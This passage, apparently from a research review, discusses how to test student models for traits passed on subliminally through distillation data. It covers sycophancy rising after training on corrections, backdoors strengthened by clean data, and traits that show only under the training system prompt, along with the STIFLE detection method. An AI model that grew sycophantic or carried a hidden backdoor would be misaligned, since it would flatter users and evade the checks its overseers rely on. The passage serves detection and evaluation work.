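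Mixing corrections from several rewriters may weaken the influence of each one. When a judge chose OLMo's preferred and rejected answers from a pool of 23 models, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with the full data. It still rose, so a student trained on answers from a varied pool still needs to be tested.

Those tests should use the same system prompt as the training data. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, 50.4% of a student's answers named wolves with the system prompt from its training, compared with 12.9% without it. The tests should also include varied questions. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Testing for one suspected trait can also miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students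 often pick up traits similar to the teacher's.

Testing a student trained only on the corrections isn't enough, because the same examples may have different effects as part of the full dataset. Clarke and colleagues showed that clean data can strengthen a backdoor.

All of these tests depend on someone thinking of the right behaviour to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method for finding and preventing subliminal transfer without knowing the trait in advance. The eight new tasks in its experiments passed on preferences for animals, so it is uncertain how well STIFLE would detect a trait like sycophancy in a set of corrections.
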